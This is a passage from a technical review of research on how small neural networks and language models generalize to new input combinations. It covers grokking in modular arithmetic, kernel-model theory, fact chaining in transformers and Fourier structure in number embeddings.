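Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, study a network simple enough to determine exactly what the embedding can contribute. It is "holomorphic", which here means that it only adds and multiplies complex numbers and raises them to whole-number powers. With ω = e^(2πi/p), the number a enters as the point ω^a on a circle, and b as ω^b. The output is

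y = Σ_j v_j · (u_j · ω^a + w_j · ω^b)^k,

where training sets u_j, v_j and w_j for each neuron, and the power k is fixed in advance. The target is the point ω^f(a,b) for the operation f.

With k=2, multiplying out the brackets gives only ω^2a, ω^(a+b) and ω^2b, however many neurons there are, so the network can compute a+b but not 2a+b. With k=3, the reverse is true. In general, the network can compute ma+nb, for small non-negative m and n, only if m+n = k. Subtraction modulo 97 would need k=97, because −b is the same as 96b. So for any practical k, even a network with a perfect circular code can't subtract, and it can add only if k=2.

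Kam and colleagues tested 39 operations modulo 97 with k from 2 to 6. The results matched the theory's predictions in 584 of 585 runs, and the exception succeeded after longer training. The network couldn't fit even the training pairs for operations it was unable to compute.

They then made the input code trainable, so that a and b could enter as any complex numbers e₁(a) and e₂(b). The output becomes

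y(a,b) = Σ_l c_l · e₁(a)^l · e₂(b)^(k−l), with l from 0 to k.

Each term is a function of a times a function of b, so every row in its p × p table is a multiple of a single row, and the table has rank 1. The rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others. A sum of k+1 such tables has rank at most k+1, whatever the embeddings are.

The target tables for p=3 show why this matters:

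| | b=0 | b=1 | b=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a+b, with a=0 | 1 | ω | ω² |
| a+b, with a=1 | ω | ω² | 1 |
| a+b, with a=2 | ω² | 1 | ω |
| ab, with a=0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ab, with a=1 | 1 | ω | ω² |
| ab, with a=2 | 1 | ω² | ω |

For addition, each row is ω times the row above, so the table has rank 1. For multiplication, no row is a weighted sum of the other two, so the rank is 3. The multiplication table modulo any prime p has rank p, so multiplication modulo 97 would need k of at least 96. With k=6, even the best embeddings leave about 93% of the target's energy unexplained.

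The experiments matched this too. With a fixed circular code, the network learned three to seven of the 39 operations, depending on k. With trainable embeddings, it learned 38 at every k, failing only on ab. It made little difference whether the embeddings started at random points on the circle or in their proper order.

Kam and colleagues call ab the irreducible obstruction, but their proof varies only the input code and keeps the output code fixed, with the answers in their usual order around the circle. If one instead orders the nonzero answers by their discrete logarithms and puts 0 at the centre, the target for multiplication is again a function of a times a function of b, and has rank 1. The failure therefore comes from the operation, the activation function and the output code together. A ReLU network with one-hot inputs can avoid this failure, and in their comparison such networks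 learned the product after a delay of thousands of steps.

### The right wave among thousands

*Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) goes beyond a good input code by giving its model waves that already combine both numbers, ω^(ra+sb), for all r and s between −M and M. The wave with r=1 and s=−1 represents the target operation, a−b modulo 97. The model only has to learn a weighted sum that picks out this wave, from 3,763 training pairs.

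| Waves supplied | Best accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| 1,369 | 99.9% |
| 2,401 | 91.2% |
| 3,249 | 50.6% |
| 4,225 | 18.5% |
| 6,561 | 6.6% |

When the researchers switched off all but 1,089 of the 4,225 waves, accuracy returned to 100%. The waves are uncorrelated over the full table but slightly correlated on the training pairs, so each unnecessary wave fits a little of the target, and thousands of these small contributions add up to errors on other pairs. Even modest errors can make an answer wrong, because its angle must be within 1.9° of the correct one. More training doesn't help, because even the best solution with this much weight decay has these errors.

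The random features in the title come from a theorem by Xu, Vardi and Safran, which shows that models with random features can generalize after a delay. The study doesn't compare random and structured features on the same task, so it is better evidence about the structured ones. It also doesn't test a code that represents each input separately, because each wave already combines a and b. But it shows that a model can have the right function available and still fail to select it.

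This suggests why the Fourier code helped so much in GrokTransfer's comparison. One layer of weights can already turn a one-hot code into any wave cos wa of a single number a. The Fourier code adds no information about the number, but it narrows the network's choice of waves to seven frequencies, much as a donor's embeddings narrow the choice to four dimensions.

For modular addition, most of the delay seems to come from finding a small set of suitable waves, and later layers that can still be trained learn to combine them quickly. The same should hold for subtraction and for other operations that become addition once the numbers are relabelled. The training answers, not the embeddings, determine which of these operations the network learns. A good input code helps much less when no relabelling simplifies the operation, or when the later layers can't form the products it needs.

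## Image generators given each coordinate separately

Pictures of simple scenes vary in several independent ways, called factors, such as the colour, shape and position of an object. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own code, a number or group of numbers that changes only when that factor changes. Researchers hope that a network with such a representation could draw a red cube after seeing only red balls and blue cubes, because the codes for "red" and "cube" both appeared in its training. The representation only supplies the codes, so the later layers still have to combine them correctly, as with numbers on circles.

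### Mixed results with disentangled codes

Much of the early work used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and redraw the image from it. One type, the β-VAE, adds a penalty of strength β meant to separate the factors in the code. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained such networks on 10% of the possible combinations of factors, then fitted simple linear models to read each factor from the code. On unseen combinations, a higher β led to worse results, and the factors were easier to read from the layers before and after the code than from the code itself.

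Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, traced the problem to codes that represent each factor with a single number. When they gave each factor a vector in a variant of the β-VAE, accuracy on unseen combinations in one image dataset rose from 47% to 98%, but a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.65 to 0.31.

Both studies tested how well a linear model can recover single factors from an image that combines them in a new way. This shows whether the code for one factor can still be read when the others change, but not whether a network can combine separate codes into a new image.

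### One spot on a grid

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the combining step directly by giving a network perfectly separated inputs. The network received two coordinates, x and y, and had to draw a 28×28 greyscale image with one blurred spot at that position. In one version, each coordinate was a list of 28 numbers with a small bump at the right place. In another, each was a single number.

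The training set left out every spot centred in one square, either in the middle of the image or in a corner. All values of x and y still appeared in other combinations, so the missing positions are held-out pairs. The main network had about 315,000 weights and four convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights all over the image. Liang and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with about 272,000 weights.

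The correct image requires an interaction between the coordinates. The pixel in column i and row j should have intensity

G(i−x) · G(j−y),

where G is a bell curve. On its own, G(i−x) is a vertical stripe and G(j−y) is a horizontal one. Their product is a spot where the stripes cross, while their sum would be a plus sign.

The networks largely failed on the missing positions, whichever input code they received. They usually drew several spots instead of one, and these tended to line up with the requested position horizontally or vertically. With some codes, the results were partly correct near the edge of the missing square, where the spots overlap the training region.

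### Superposed memories

Liang and colleagues argue that the networks had memorized the training images and superposed them when asked for a new position. If D(x,y) is the image that the network draws, then at the missing positions they found that, approximately,

D(x,y) ≈ D(x,ȳ) + D(x̄,y),

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input codes over the training set. The first image on the right depends only on x and the second only on y, so their sum is an additive function. The network therefore produces the required interaction on training pairs but mostly loses it on new ones.

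To explain this, Liang and colleagues propose that later layers mix the two coordinates again and overwrite the separate codes. They trained linear probes to read x and y from each layer, and also computed a factorization score, which compares how a layer's activations change after a small step in x and after a small step in y. If g_xx and g_yy are the squared sizes of these two changes and g_xy is their inner product, the score is

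1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy).

It equals 1 if the two changes are perpendicular. Both measures declined fairly gradually with depth. A map of how strongly each layer stretches the plane of coordinates showed clearer distortion, especially around the missing square.

These measurements are weaker evidence than the images themselves. Away from the edges of the image, a correct spot and a plus sign both have a factorization score of 1, so the score doesn't distinguish multiplying the stripes from adding them. The distortion may not be the cause of the failures, because fully connected networks also failed even though their distortion seemed to go in the opposite direction. In a separate experiment, a network learned to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, it blended the images at 160° and 200°, although a two-dimensional map of its activations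 stayed smooth. Only one factor varied, so superposition isn't limited to tasks that combine factors.

### Drawing each coordinate in the image

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the networks succeed, and both force the networks to draw each coordinate separately in the image. The first adds training images of a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y, with the other coordinate set to −1. There are 56 stripes for 28×28 images. A network trained only on stripes drew plus signs at the missing positions, although it had never received two actual coordinates together. When the training set also included some spots from outside the missing corner, the network drew proper spots inside it.

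A ReLU is enough to turn a plus sign into a spot. If the two stripes that form the plus sign each have intensity 1, their sum is 2 where they cross, 1 on the arms and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU leaves 1 at the crossing and 0 elsewhere. The trained networks seem to work similarly, since neurons in early layers responded to stripes and those in later layers to spots. Convolutional layers use the same weights across the whole image, which probably helps a threshold learned on spots in one part of the image to work in another.

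Adding stripes also greatly reduces the number of training images needed. Liang and colleagues measured how many a network needs to place 90% of its outputs correctly. For images with sides of N pixels, the number grew roughly as N³ when the network trained on spots alone. A mix of about 2N stripes and 7N spots was enough, or 252 images for N=28. Doubling N would double the size of this mix, but would multiply the number of spots needed without stripes by about eight.

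The accuracy measure depends only on where the darkest pixel is. A plus sign is darkest where its stripes cross, so a network trained only on stripes can score well without drawing a spot. This matters less for the networks trained on the combined set, because they learned to draw spots and the amount of data they needed still grew only linearly.

The second remedy changes the network instead of the data. Each value of x and each value of y gets its own trainable 28×28 matrix, built from a few products of a column vector and a row vector. One penalty concentrates each matrix on as few of these products as possible, and another discourages variation within the vectors. If one of the two vectors is constant, their product is a stripe, and stripe-like patterns did appear during training. With both penalties, the network could draw spots in the missing corner without being trained on any stripes.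 Without them, it had the lowest error on positions it was trained on but the highest on missing ones, so giving the code the shape of an image is not enough on its own.

Both remedies also depend on knowing how to draw one factor alone. A stripe is an obvious way to draw a coordinate, but it is less clear how to draw an object's shape without giving it a size and position. Liang and colleagues don't claim that their approach works for every kind of factor.

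### What a model with fixed features can compute

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, offer a theory that predicts this kind of additive failure. It concerns kernel models, in which the features computed from an input are fixed and training adjusts only the weights that add them up. The output for an input z is then a weighted sum over the training examples t,

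f(z) = Σ_t a_t · K(z,t),

where K(z,t) measures how similar the features of z and t are, and training sets the coefficients a_t.

The theory assumes that the features are "compositionally structured", meaning that K depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. Giving every component a one-hot code satisfies this condition, and so does passing those codes through very wide layers with random weights.

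Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that such a model is "conjunction-wise additive". Its output is a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components in the input that also appeared in a training example.

With two components, the proof takes only a few lines. Let κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ be the similarities of inputs that share zero, one or two components. Let A be the sum of all coefficients, A_x the sum for training examples whose first component is x, and B_y the sum for those whose second component is y. If the pair (x,y) is new, no training example shares both components with it, so

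f(x,y) = κ₀A + (κ₁−κ₀)(A_x + B_y).

For a new pair, the model's output is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. A pair in the training set has an additional term, (κ₂−2κ₁+κ₀) · a_xy, which belongs to that pair alone. As long as κ₂−2κ₁+κ₀ isn't zero, this term lets the model fit any training table. New pairs don't have this term, so the mixed difference M is always zero on a rectangle of four new pairs.

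Exclusive or, which is addition modulo 2, shows the consequence. Suppose the model learns 0+0=0, 0+1=1 and 1+0=1, with a target of −1 for the answer 0 and +1 for the answer 1. Take κ₀=0, κ₁=1 and κ₂=3. The coefficients that fit all three examples are −5/7 for (0,0) and 4/7 for each of the others. At (0,0), for instance, the output is

3·(−5/7) + 4/7 + 4/7 = −1.

The new pair (1,1) shares one component with (0,1), one with (1,0) and none with (0,0). The model's output for this pair is 4/7 + 4/7 = 8/7, so it classifies the pair as 1 when the correct answer is 0. A different κ₂ would change the size of this output but not its sign.

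The spots are out of reach for the same reason. For a pixel in column i and row j, the correct images have the mixed difference

M = [G(i−x) − G(i−x′)] · [G(j−y) − G(j−y′)],

which is generally not zero, while a kernel model must have M=0 whenever all four positions lie in the missing square. The theory doesn't apply exactly to Liang and colleagues' networks, because their features can change during training and most of their input codes make neighbouring coordinates similar. Still, the sum of two images that they observed is the form of output it predicts.

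### Three components, and two ways to go wrong

Kernel models can use interactions on new inputs if the relevant combinations occurred in training. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, the category depends on one of two features, and the context determines which. Certain pairs of features never occur together in training, but every feature occurs in every context. The model can therefore add a value for the context and first feature to a value for the context and second feature, with the irrelevant feature's value set to zero.

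Training doesn't always produce this solution. In the hardest version, the training set omits every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. The context alone then predicts two thirds of the training labels but predicts the wrong category in every omitted case. Some kernel models got all the omitted cases right and others got all of them wrong, depending on how strongly their features represented pairs of components. Convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on images scored below chance.

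Even on a purely additive task, a model can give wrong answers to new pairs if it stores part of each training answer under a specific pair. Suppose a kernel model learns to add numbers from −4 to 4, without a modulus, from all pairs that include a 0. With κ₀=0, κ₁=2 and κ₂=5, its answers to new pairs are two thirds of the correct sum, so it gives about 4.67 for 3+4. Training on all pairs that include at least one of four numbers, such as −2, −1, 1 and 2, raises this fraction to 0.89. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this effect a memorization leak. They found similar shrinkage in deep networks that added values assigned to pairs of handwritten digits or photographs, although their formula did not predict its exact size.

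### When training changes the features

The theory also covers some networks in which every weight is trainable. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) explains that kernel models describe learning in networks that are very wide or start with large weights. In other networks, training can change the features substantially, and the theorem does not limit what they can do on new pairs.

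Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate this with six items in two hidden classes (A, B, C and D, E, F). The network learns whether the items in some pairs are equivalent and has to infer the rest. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. This task has the same structure as exclusive or, so kernel models can't do it. ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons also failed when they started with large weights, but they generalized when they started with very small ones.

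In the successful networks, each neuron had the same weights for equivalent items. A and B therefore had the same effect on the neuron, so what it had learned about B and C also applied to A and C. Training had given some pairs of items more similar codes than others, which the theory's definition of compositional structure rules out. Networks change their codes in a similar way when they learn circles for modular addition.

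Networks that can change their features may still fail to generalize. A convolutional network trained on a version of the task with handwritten digits did not generalize at all when the two digits lay on top of each other, but did better the farther apart they were. Liang and colleagues' networks could also change their features, but they superposed memorized images. The theory doesn't predict which networks will learn suitable features.

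The theory also only partly describes the disentangled codes that networks learn from images. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 such models, whose features deviated substantially from the structure the theory assumes. Averaged over many versions of each task, the outputs on new combinations were still mostly additive, and no type of model generalized systematically on the equivalence task. But the theory's prediction of which models would add most accurately did not hold.

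*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* notes that researchers can guarantee correct answers on new combinations by building a suitable operation into the network. But the network can then learn only tasks that fit that operation. If the operation just adds a value for each component, the network cannot learn exclusive-or.

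## Reusing a learned operation on new inputs

A network that can add 17 and 19 learned to do so from numbers in one form. It may fail when the 17 comes as a letter that stands for it, as a handwritten symbol, or as the result of an earlier step inside the network. Researchers have trained small networks on all three cases. In each case, the network already has a suitable operation, and the question is whether it can apply that operation to the new input.

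### Numbers behind letters

The transformer in *Assign and Add* completes sequences such as

c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?

Addition is modulo 59, so the answer is 36. Each operand is a number or one of 12 variables, whose values change from one sequence to the next. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single MLP of 512 neurons.

The researchers withheld two kinds of combination from training. About 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers never appeared in any form, so if 1+3 was missing, c+3 with c=1 and 1+c with c=3 were missing too. Some variables also never appeared as the left operand, and others never appeared as the right one. The trained network answered correctly 99.4% of the time on withheld pairs of numbers and 99.6% of the time on variables in withheld positions.

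The split between training and withheld data doesn't seem to keep pairs like 1+3 and 3+1 together. If the researchers chose pairs independently, about 70% of the withheld pairs appeared in the training data in reverse order. But even if all the errors fell on the other 30%, the network got about 98% of those right, so it did learn to add new combinations.

The model finds the value of a letter in two steps. In the first attention layer, each number in an assignment picks up the letter before it, and the equals sign picks up the two operands, so both the number 17 and the equals sign now carry a label for b. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to numbers whose label matches its own and retrieves 17. This is a variant of an "induction head", a circuit that finds an earlier match and copies what came with it. When the operands are plain numbers, the equals sign reads them directly.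 In both cases, the MLP should receive the same input, the sum of two vectors, one for each number.

Measurements support this. The vector that reaches the MLP has a cosine similarity close to 1 with the expected sum. Sequences that pose the same addition in different forms, such as b+4 with b=3 and plain 3+4, also produce very similar vectors. Probes can read the answer only after the MLP. The researchers also ran the addition circuit on its own, giving the MLP the expected sum for every pair of numbers and passing its output to the output weights. The result was right for 99.94% of the pairs, all but two.

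The isolated run is the closest thing to causal evidence. It shows that the MLP can add without the layers that look up variables. It is fairly safe to infer that the MLP also does the adding when the operands are variables, because the vectors are nearly identical in both cases and the same weights will process them in nearly the same way. An interchange intervention would strengthen this inference. Pasting the vector from 20+19 into a run on b+19 with b=17 should change the answer from 36 to 39. The network also has only one MLP, so it has less room for separate addition circuits than a deeper network would.

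The network first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 updates. Accuracy on variables jumped between updates 5,300 and 5,400, when the equals sign began attending to letters. Accuracy on variables in withheld positions caught up only around update 15,000. Until then, the network failed completely on additions of two variables with b on the right, even though it could already add. The equals sign attended too little to b in that position, so the number assigned to b didn't reach the MLP. In a second run, the letter k on the left caused similar trouble. A low score on these sequences could therefore be mistaken for an inability to add.

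The paper also gives a theoretical reason why the network learns to use variables after it learns to add. Retrieving the right number lowers the loss only if a later part of the network can add it. In a simplified model that can already add, the first gradient step on sequences with one variable mainly strengthens the match between identical letters. The theorem assumes that the first attention layer is already in place, so it explains only part of the learning order.

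### Numbers as handwritten letters

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained such models to add modulo 23. Each number is represented by a letter, from A for 0 to W for 22. The model receives images of two handwritten letters and has to draw the letter for their sum, so given I and G (8 and 6) it should draw O (14). The models were trained on 90% of the pairs, and the two orders of a pair were either both in the training set or both held out.

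In the simplest version, each number always has the same image. The model is a one-layer transformer that treats each operand and the unfinished result as one token. It memorized the training pairs first and became almost perfect on held-out pairs much later.

A Fourier analysis shows that attention multiplies waves in the two numbers, a and b. The attention scores and the vectors that attention passes on contain waves that each depend on only one number, mostly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the layer's feedforward network (an MLP), these waves have largely disappeared, and products such as cos wa · sin wb dominate. The model therefore multiplies before its neurons apply their nonlinear function, as the Clock algorithm requires.

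To check that the products form waves in a+b, Kim and colleagues also examined particular directions in the activations. Along one of them, the activation at frequency 1 is about

138,910 · cos wa · cos wb − 139,849 · sin wa · sin wb,

which is almost exactly a wave in a+b. The formulas for waves in a+b explain 87–96% of the variance at the four main frequencies and at most 1% at the others. This is the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, but the evidence is slightly weaker here. Their directions came from the output weights for each answer, which a model that draws images doesn't have. Kim and colleagues instead estimated the directions from runs in which they had placed the correct image in the result slot. The activations clearly contain the sum, but the method doesn't establish that the later weights read it along those directions.

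When each number had 256 different images, the one-layer model no longer generalized, and making it wider didn't help. Adding a feedforward layer before attention let it reach 94% accuracy. Without this layer, images of different letters were still mixed together when they reached attention. The added layer sorted them into clearer clusters, one for each letter. Two ordinary layers also worked, probably because the first can do the sorting. In this model, attention could combine the numbers only after an earlier layer had given different images of the same number a similar code.

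It's hard to tell how much of the 94% comes from new pairs of numbers. Kim and colleagues describe a test set with 11 pairs of images for each of the 529 pairs of numbers. If the 94% refers to this whole set, nine tenths of the test used pairs of numbers from training, and a model that got all of those right could score 94% with only 40% of the new pairs right. It's also unclear whether any of the handwriting was new.

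The model adds during only part of the drawing process. At various points in the 50 steps, Kim and colleagues replaced the unfinished drawing with a wrong letter, blurred by the amount of noise normal for that step. Early on, the model could still turn it into the right letter, but from step 20 it never did. Neuron activity also spread from a few frequencies to many as the drawing progressed. Across several moduli and two sets of handwriting, the point at which it spread fastest predicted the step at which the model stopped correcting the letter (R² = 0.84).

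The two operands were still present in the same form after step 20. The model probably failed because a nearly finished letter in the result slot was always the correct answer during training. The model only had to clean up that letter, so it did not need to add at that stage.

### Chaining facts and comparing them

The same problem occurs when the operation is to look up a fact. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied questions that need two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step and the starting point for the second. The network had to give the final answer without first writing down the bridge entity.

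The training data included 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. The network learned each fact separately. For 95% of the facts, the training data also included some of the two-step questions that combine them. The other 5%, called isolated facts below, never appeared in a two-step question during training.

The network first fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates. Up to that point, it had never got more than 9.2% of new questions about the chained facts right. After about 50 times as many updates, it got nearly all of them right. On questions that combine two isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million updates, although it could recall each fact separately.

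To find out why, Wang and colleagues decoded the network's internal values and swapped some of them between runs, and found a serial circuit. In the example, the first five of the eight layers look up Barack's wife and store Michelle at the position of the word "wife". The last three layers combine Michelle with "born" to look up the year. Each layer has its own weights, so the network needs two copies of "Michelle was born in 1964", one in the lower layers for answering the simple question and one in the upper layers for the second step of a chain. Training on an isolated fact does not push the network to store the upper copy. In questions about isolated facts, the bridge entity and the second relation both appeared correctly after layer five, so the failure must occur in the second lookup.

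The same type of transformer did generalize to isolated facts when it had to compare two entities, for example to determine which of two people is younger. The lower layers look up both ages in parallel, each at the position of its person, and the upper layers compare them. Both lookups use the copy of the facts in the lower layers, which also exists for isolated facts.

The comparison task also demands less of the upper layers. There were 20 attributes with 20 possible values each, so each attribute had 400 possible pairs of values. In the main experiment's data, each of these pairs occurred about 16 times on average. Even when the people are unfamiliar, their ages reach the upper layers as familiar values in a familiar form. In a chain, the upper layers have to look up a fact that they did not have to look up before.

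### Which of the two facts causes the failure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used similar data in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, but also tested questions with only one isolated fact. They compared an ordinary transformer with a looped one, which runs the same four layers twice and so uses the same weights for both steps.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
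|---|---|---|---|
| chained | chained | 100% | 100% |
| isolated | chained | improves late in training | 97% |
| chained | isolated | near chance | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | near chance | 84% |

Only an isolated second fact remains an obstacle for the ordinary transformer. An isolated first fact works if the upper layers receive the bridge entity from it in the same form as from other facts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the bridge entity's vector with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Vectors from chained facts became interchangeable first, as accuracy on new questions about those facts rose. Vectors from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as the results in the second row of the table improved.

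Zhang and colleagues also found that, on a simple question, the network has computed the answer by layer five, and a linear map predicts the rest of the computation almost perfectly. Training on single facts therefore teaches the upper layers to pass on an answer, not to look one up. They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presenting each entity and relation as an internal vector. Accuracy on the two failing types of question rose substantially, without any training on two-step questions about those facts. However, this training both stores the facts in the upper layers and trains those layers to use internal vectors as input, so the result doesn't show which of the two was missing.

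Looping removes the storage problem, because a fact learned once is available in both steps. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), a four-layer transformer never correctly answered questions about two isolated facts when its layers ran once, but learned to when they ran two or more times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, stayed at zero accuracy however long it trained. But looping isn't always enough. When Zhang and colleagues used a more modern transformer design, the looped network answered only 54% of such questions correctly.

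### Facts taught after training

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether a looped network that has learned to chain facts can use a new fact in either step. They used transformers that share weights between steps. After the main training, they taught the networks 2,000 new facts. To prevent forgetting, they also repeated 8,000 old facts, together with two-step questions that used only those old facts.

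The network could use the new facts almost immediately as the first step of a question whose second step was an old fact. It failed when a new fact was the second step, even when it had recovered the right bridge entity. To use new facts there, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that included chains with the new facts. Both steps use the same weights, so this failure is hard to explain by a missing second copy of the facts.

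He and colleagues also questioned whether high accuracy on new questions means that a network has learned to chain facts. They looked for what they call the generalization circuit, a path that recovers the bridge entity in the middle layers and uses it to find the answer. In a normal run, the network fitted the training data after about 100,000 updates. After another 200,000, it consistently recovered the bridge entity in questions about isolated facts, but its answers to those questions didn't settle until about a million updates in total.

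They then repeated the training with extra two-step questions, each pairing a formerly isolated fact with a chained one. When these formerly isolated facts appeared in both the first and second positions, the circuit formed without the long delay. Within 300,000 updates, every correct answer to a question about two such facts came with a correctly recovered bridge entity. When the facts appeared only in the second position, accuracy on the test questions still rose late in training, as it does in grokking, but the middle layers no longer showed the correct bridge entity. After this network memorized the new facts, it couldn't chain them with old ones.

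A network can therefore generalize without the circuit, and its accuracy on questions about old facts doesn't show whether it can use new ones. It is less certain that the second network had no bridge, because He and colleagues looked for one by decoding the hidden vectors with the output weights, which would miss a bridge stored in a different form. The network's failure with new facts suggests that it worked differently, but He and colleagues don't identify what it did instead.

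### The format of the operand

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, isolated a cause that may also explain the trouble with new facts. They trained a looped transformer on facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, but on two-step questions about only the first group. This is a harder test than isolating 5% of the facts, because no fact about the second group appeared in a two-step question during training. The network correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group, but only 8.3% of those about the second.

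A single pass through the layers was enough to recall any fact, and after the first pass, decoding gave the correct bridge entity with a probability of almost 1 in both groups. But the vector that held the bridge had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that entity's input embedding, which the layers had received when they learned the entity's facts. In the earlier example, the network had learned to use Michelle's embedding to look up when she was born, but in the second pass it had to look up the same fact from a rather different vector.

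Fu and colleagues then changed this vector between the two passes, without retraining the network. They decoded the entity with the highest score and mixed its embedding into the vector. With 10% of the embedding, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With about half, it approached 100% for both groups. The decoded entity came from the vector itself, so the intervention didn't supply an answer from outside. The embedding may have helped partly by drowning out noise, but either way, the second pass received an input closer to those it had received in training. DiscoLoop, their new design, builds a similar correction into the network.

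These experiments suggest that a network can reuse an operation only if the operand reaches it in the format the operation was trained to receive. It isn't enough for the information to be present, since a probe would have found the bridge entity in Fu and colleagues' network with near certainty. "Format" must be defined without reference to whether the answer is right, or the condition would be true by definition. One option is to compare the operand's vector with the vector the same operand produces when it enters directly, as *Assign and Add* and Fu and colleagues both do.

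Only Fu and colleagues changed the format while keeping the weights fixed. The extra layer in the diffusion model changed the format of the numbers but also made the network deeper. For the newly taught facts, a format mismatch is a plausible explanation, but nobody has reported trying the same correction.

The right format also doesn't help if the network lacks the operation or the fact. For example, the upper layers of an ordinary transformer may never have stored Michelle's year of birth, in which case no version of her vector will retrieve it. A researcher can test whether the format is the problem by replacing the operand's vector with one for the same operand that the operation is known to accept. If the answer becomes correct, the format was the problem, but if it stays wrong, the network probably lacks the operation or the fact at that point in the network.

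## Numbers and addition in large language models

Large language models also represent numbers as points on circles, although they learn mostly from ordinary text rather than arithmetic tables. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces called tokens. In several of the models below, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token with its own embedding, so researchers can apply the same Fourier analysis as in modular addition. But they can't check every input a language model might receive, and a model with billions of weights could use several methods of adding at once.

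### Peaks in the spectrum and readable remainders

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, computed the spectrum of the number embeddings in language models of several designs, including GPT-2, Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Mamba, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. All of them had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A period of 10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does. Fu and colleagues call this agreement spectral convergence. But the same peaks appeared when they replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

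A stricter test is the mod-T probe, a linear classifier trained to predict, from the embedding of a number n, the remainder when n is divided by T. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. Fu and colleagues call it geometric convergence when different models arrange their embeddings so that such a probe succeeds.

Their main theorem shows that a spectrum can have power at period T while the remainders stay unreadable. The proof writes n as r+mT, where r is the remainder, and uses an embedding that is a single number:

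e(n) = Ar + Bm.

For T=10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number, so 37 has r=7 and m=3. With A=1 and B=0, the embedding is the last digit, and a linear probe can read it perfectly. With A=B=1, the embedding is r+m, so 37, 46 and 55 all get the embedding 10. The numbers from 0 to 999 then share only 109 different embeddings, and no two numbers with the same embedding have the same last digit. A probe assigns one digit to each embedding, so it can be right about at most one number per embedding. That is at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers, or 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

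The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because every last digit occurs with the same hundred values of m. With A=B=1, it is still about a hundred times the power at the neighbouring frequencies, so a plot of the spectrum would show a clear peak. (The peak doesn't survive every choice of B. With B=10, the formula becomes e(n)=n, a straight line whose spectrum has no visible peak at period 10.)

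The theorem also has a converse, which is that a linear probe does no better than guessing if the embeddings have no power at period T or its overtones. This holds for logistic regression, the type of probe that Fu and colleagues use, but not for every linear rule. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, there is no power at period 2, yet a rule that classifies numbers with negative embeddings as even and the rest as odd is right about four of the six.

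Trained networks can also have strong Fourier peaks without readable remainders. Fu and colleagues trained several models with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. At period 10, the probe scored 85 on the transformer, getting about 87% of the last digits right. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe score was at chance. Its embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that they obscured the differences between last digits. An LSTM with residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, did learn readable remainders, so the architecture caused the failure, not the data.

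The training text matters as well. Fu and colleagues altered it in several ways and trained the transformer again each time:

| Training text | Probe score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| original | 85.4 |
| at most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| at most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
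| every number drawn at random, with the original frequencies | chance |

The peaks were nearly identical in all seven cases. A model therefore learns the peaks from how often each number occurs, and learns readable remainders from the words and other numbers near it.

A low probe score doesn't always mean that the information is missing. On the original text, the transformer scored 85.4 at period 10 (about 87% correct) and 63.5 at period 5 (about 71% correct). But the last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, so reading 87% of the last digits correctly is enough to get at least 87% of these remainders right. A linear probe for period 5 has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, which it probably can't do when they lie on opposite sides of a circle.

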